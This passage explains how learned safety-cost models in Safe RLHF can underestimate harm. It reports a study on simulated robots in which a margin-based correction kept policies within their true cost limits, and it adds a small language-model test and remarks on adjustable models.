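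The constraint also applies to a learned safety score, which may underestimate the true harm. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, studied this on simulated robots, where the true cost is available. They trained cost models on comparisons and safety labels, as Safe RLHF does, and then trained policies to stay within the learned limits. In three navigation tasks, the policies' true costs were as follows:

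| Task | True limit | Trained on true costs | Standard learned costs | Corrected learned costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Press buttons | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

The policies with standard learned costs exceeded the true limit by 20% to 35%. Li, Ruan and Geng attribute this to a few runs with extremely high costs, which occur because a robot that hits one obstacle is likely to hit more. The cost model learns from comparisons that show which run was worse but not by how much, so it spreads its scores too evenly. The average learned cost is then too low, and the multiplier stops rising too early.

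Their correction requires unsafe runs to score above a positive margin instead of just above zero, which stretches the upper end of the scale. A margin of 1 worked best, while a margin of 2 made the policies too cautious. Tightening the limit for the standard cost model also made the robot safer, but reduced its reward more. When the safety standard exists only in people's judgments, a developer also doesn't know how much to tighten the limit.

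Li, Ruan and Geng also ran a small test on a 1-billion-parameter language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and the corrected method had a win rate of 82.1% on harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, while their win rates on helpfulness were nearly equal. No true cost exists for these answers, so the test can't show whether either model stayed within the intended limit.

With an adjustable model, the cost model's error may also vary between settings. A cost model trained mostly on serious answers might miss harmful advice written as a joke, and so underestimate harm most when users ask for humor. The multiplier for that setting would then be too low, even if the developer had trained it separately. To catch this, people would need to label answers from the whole range of weights, especially from settings where the soft objectives conflict most with safety.
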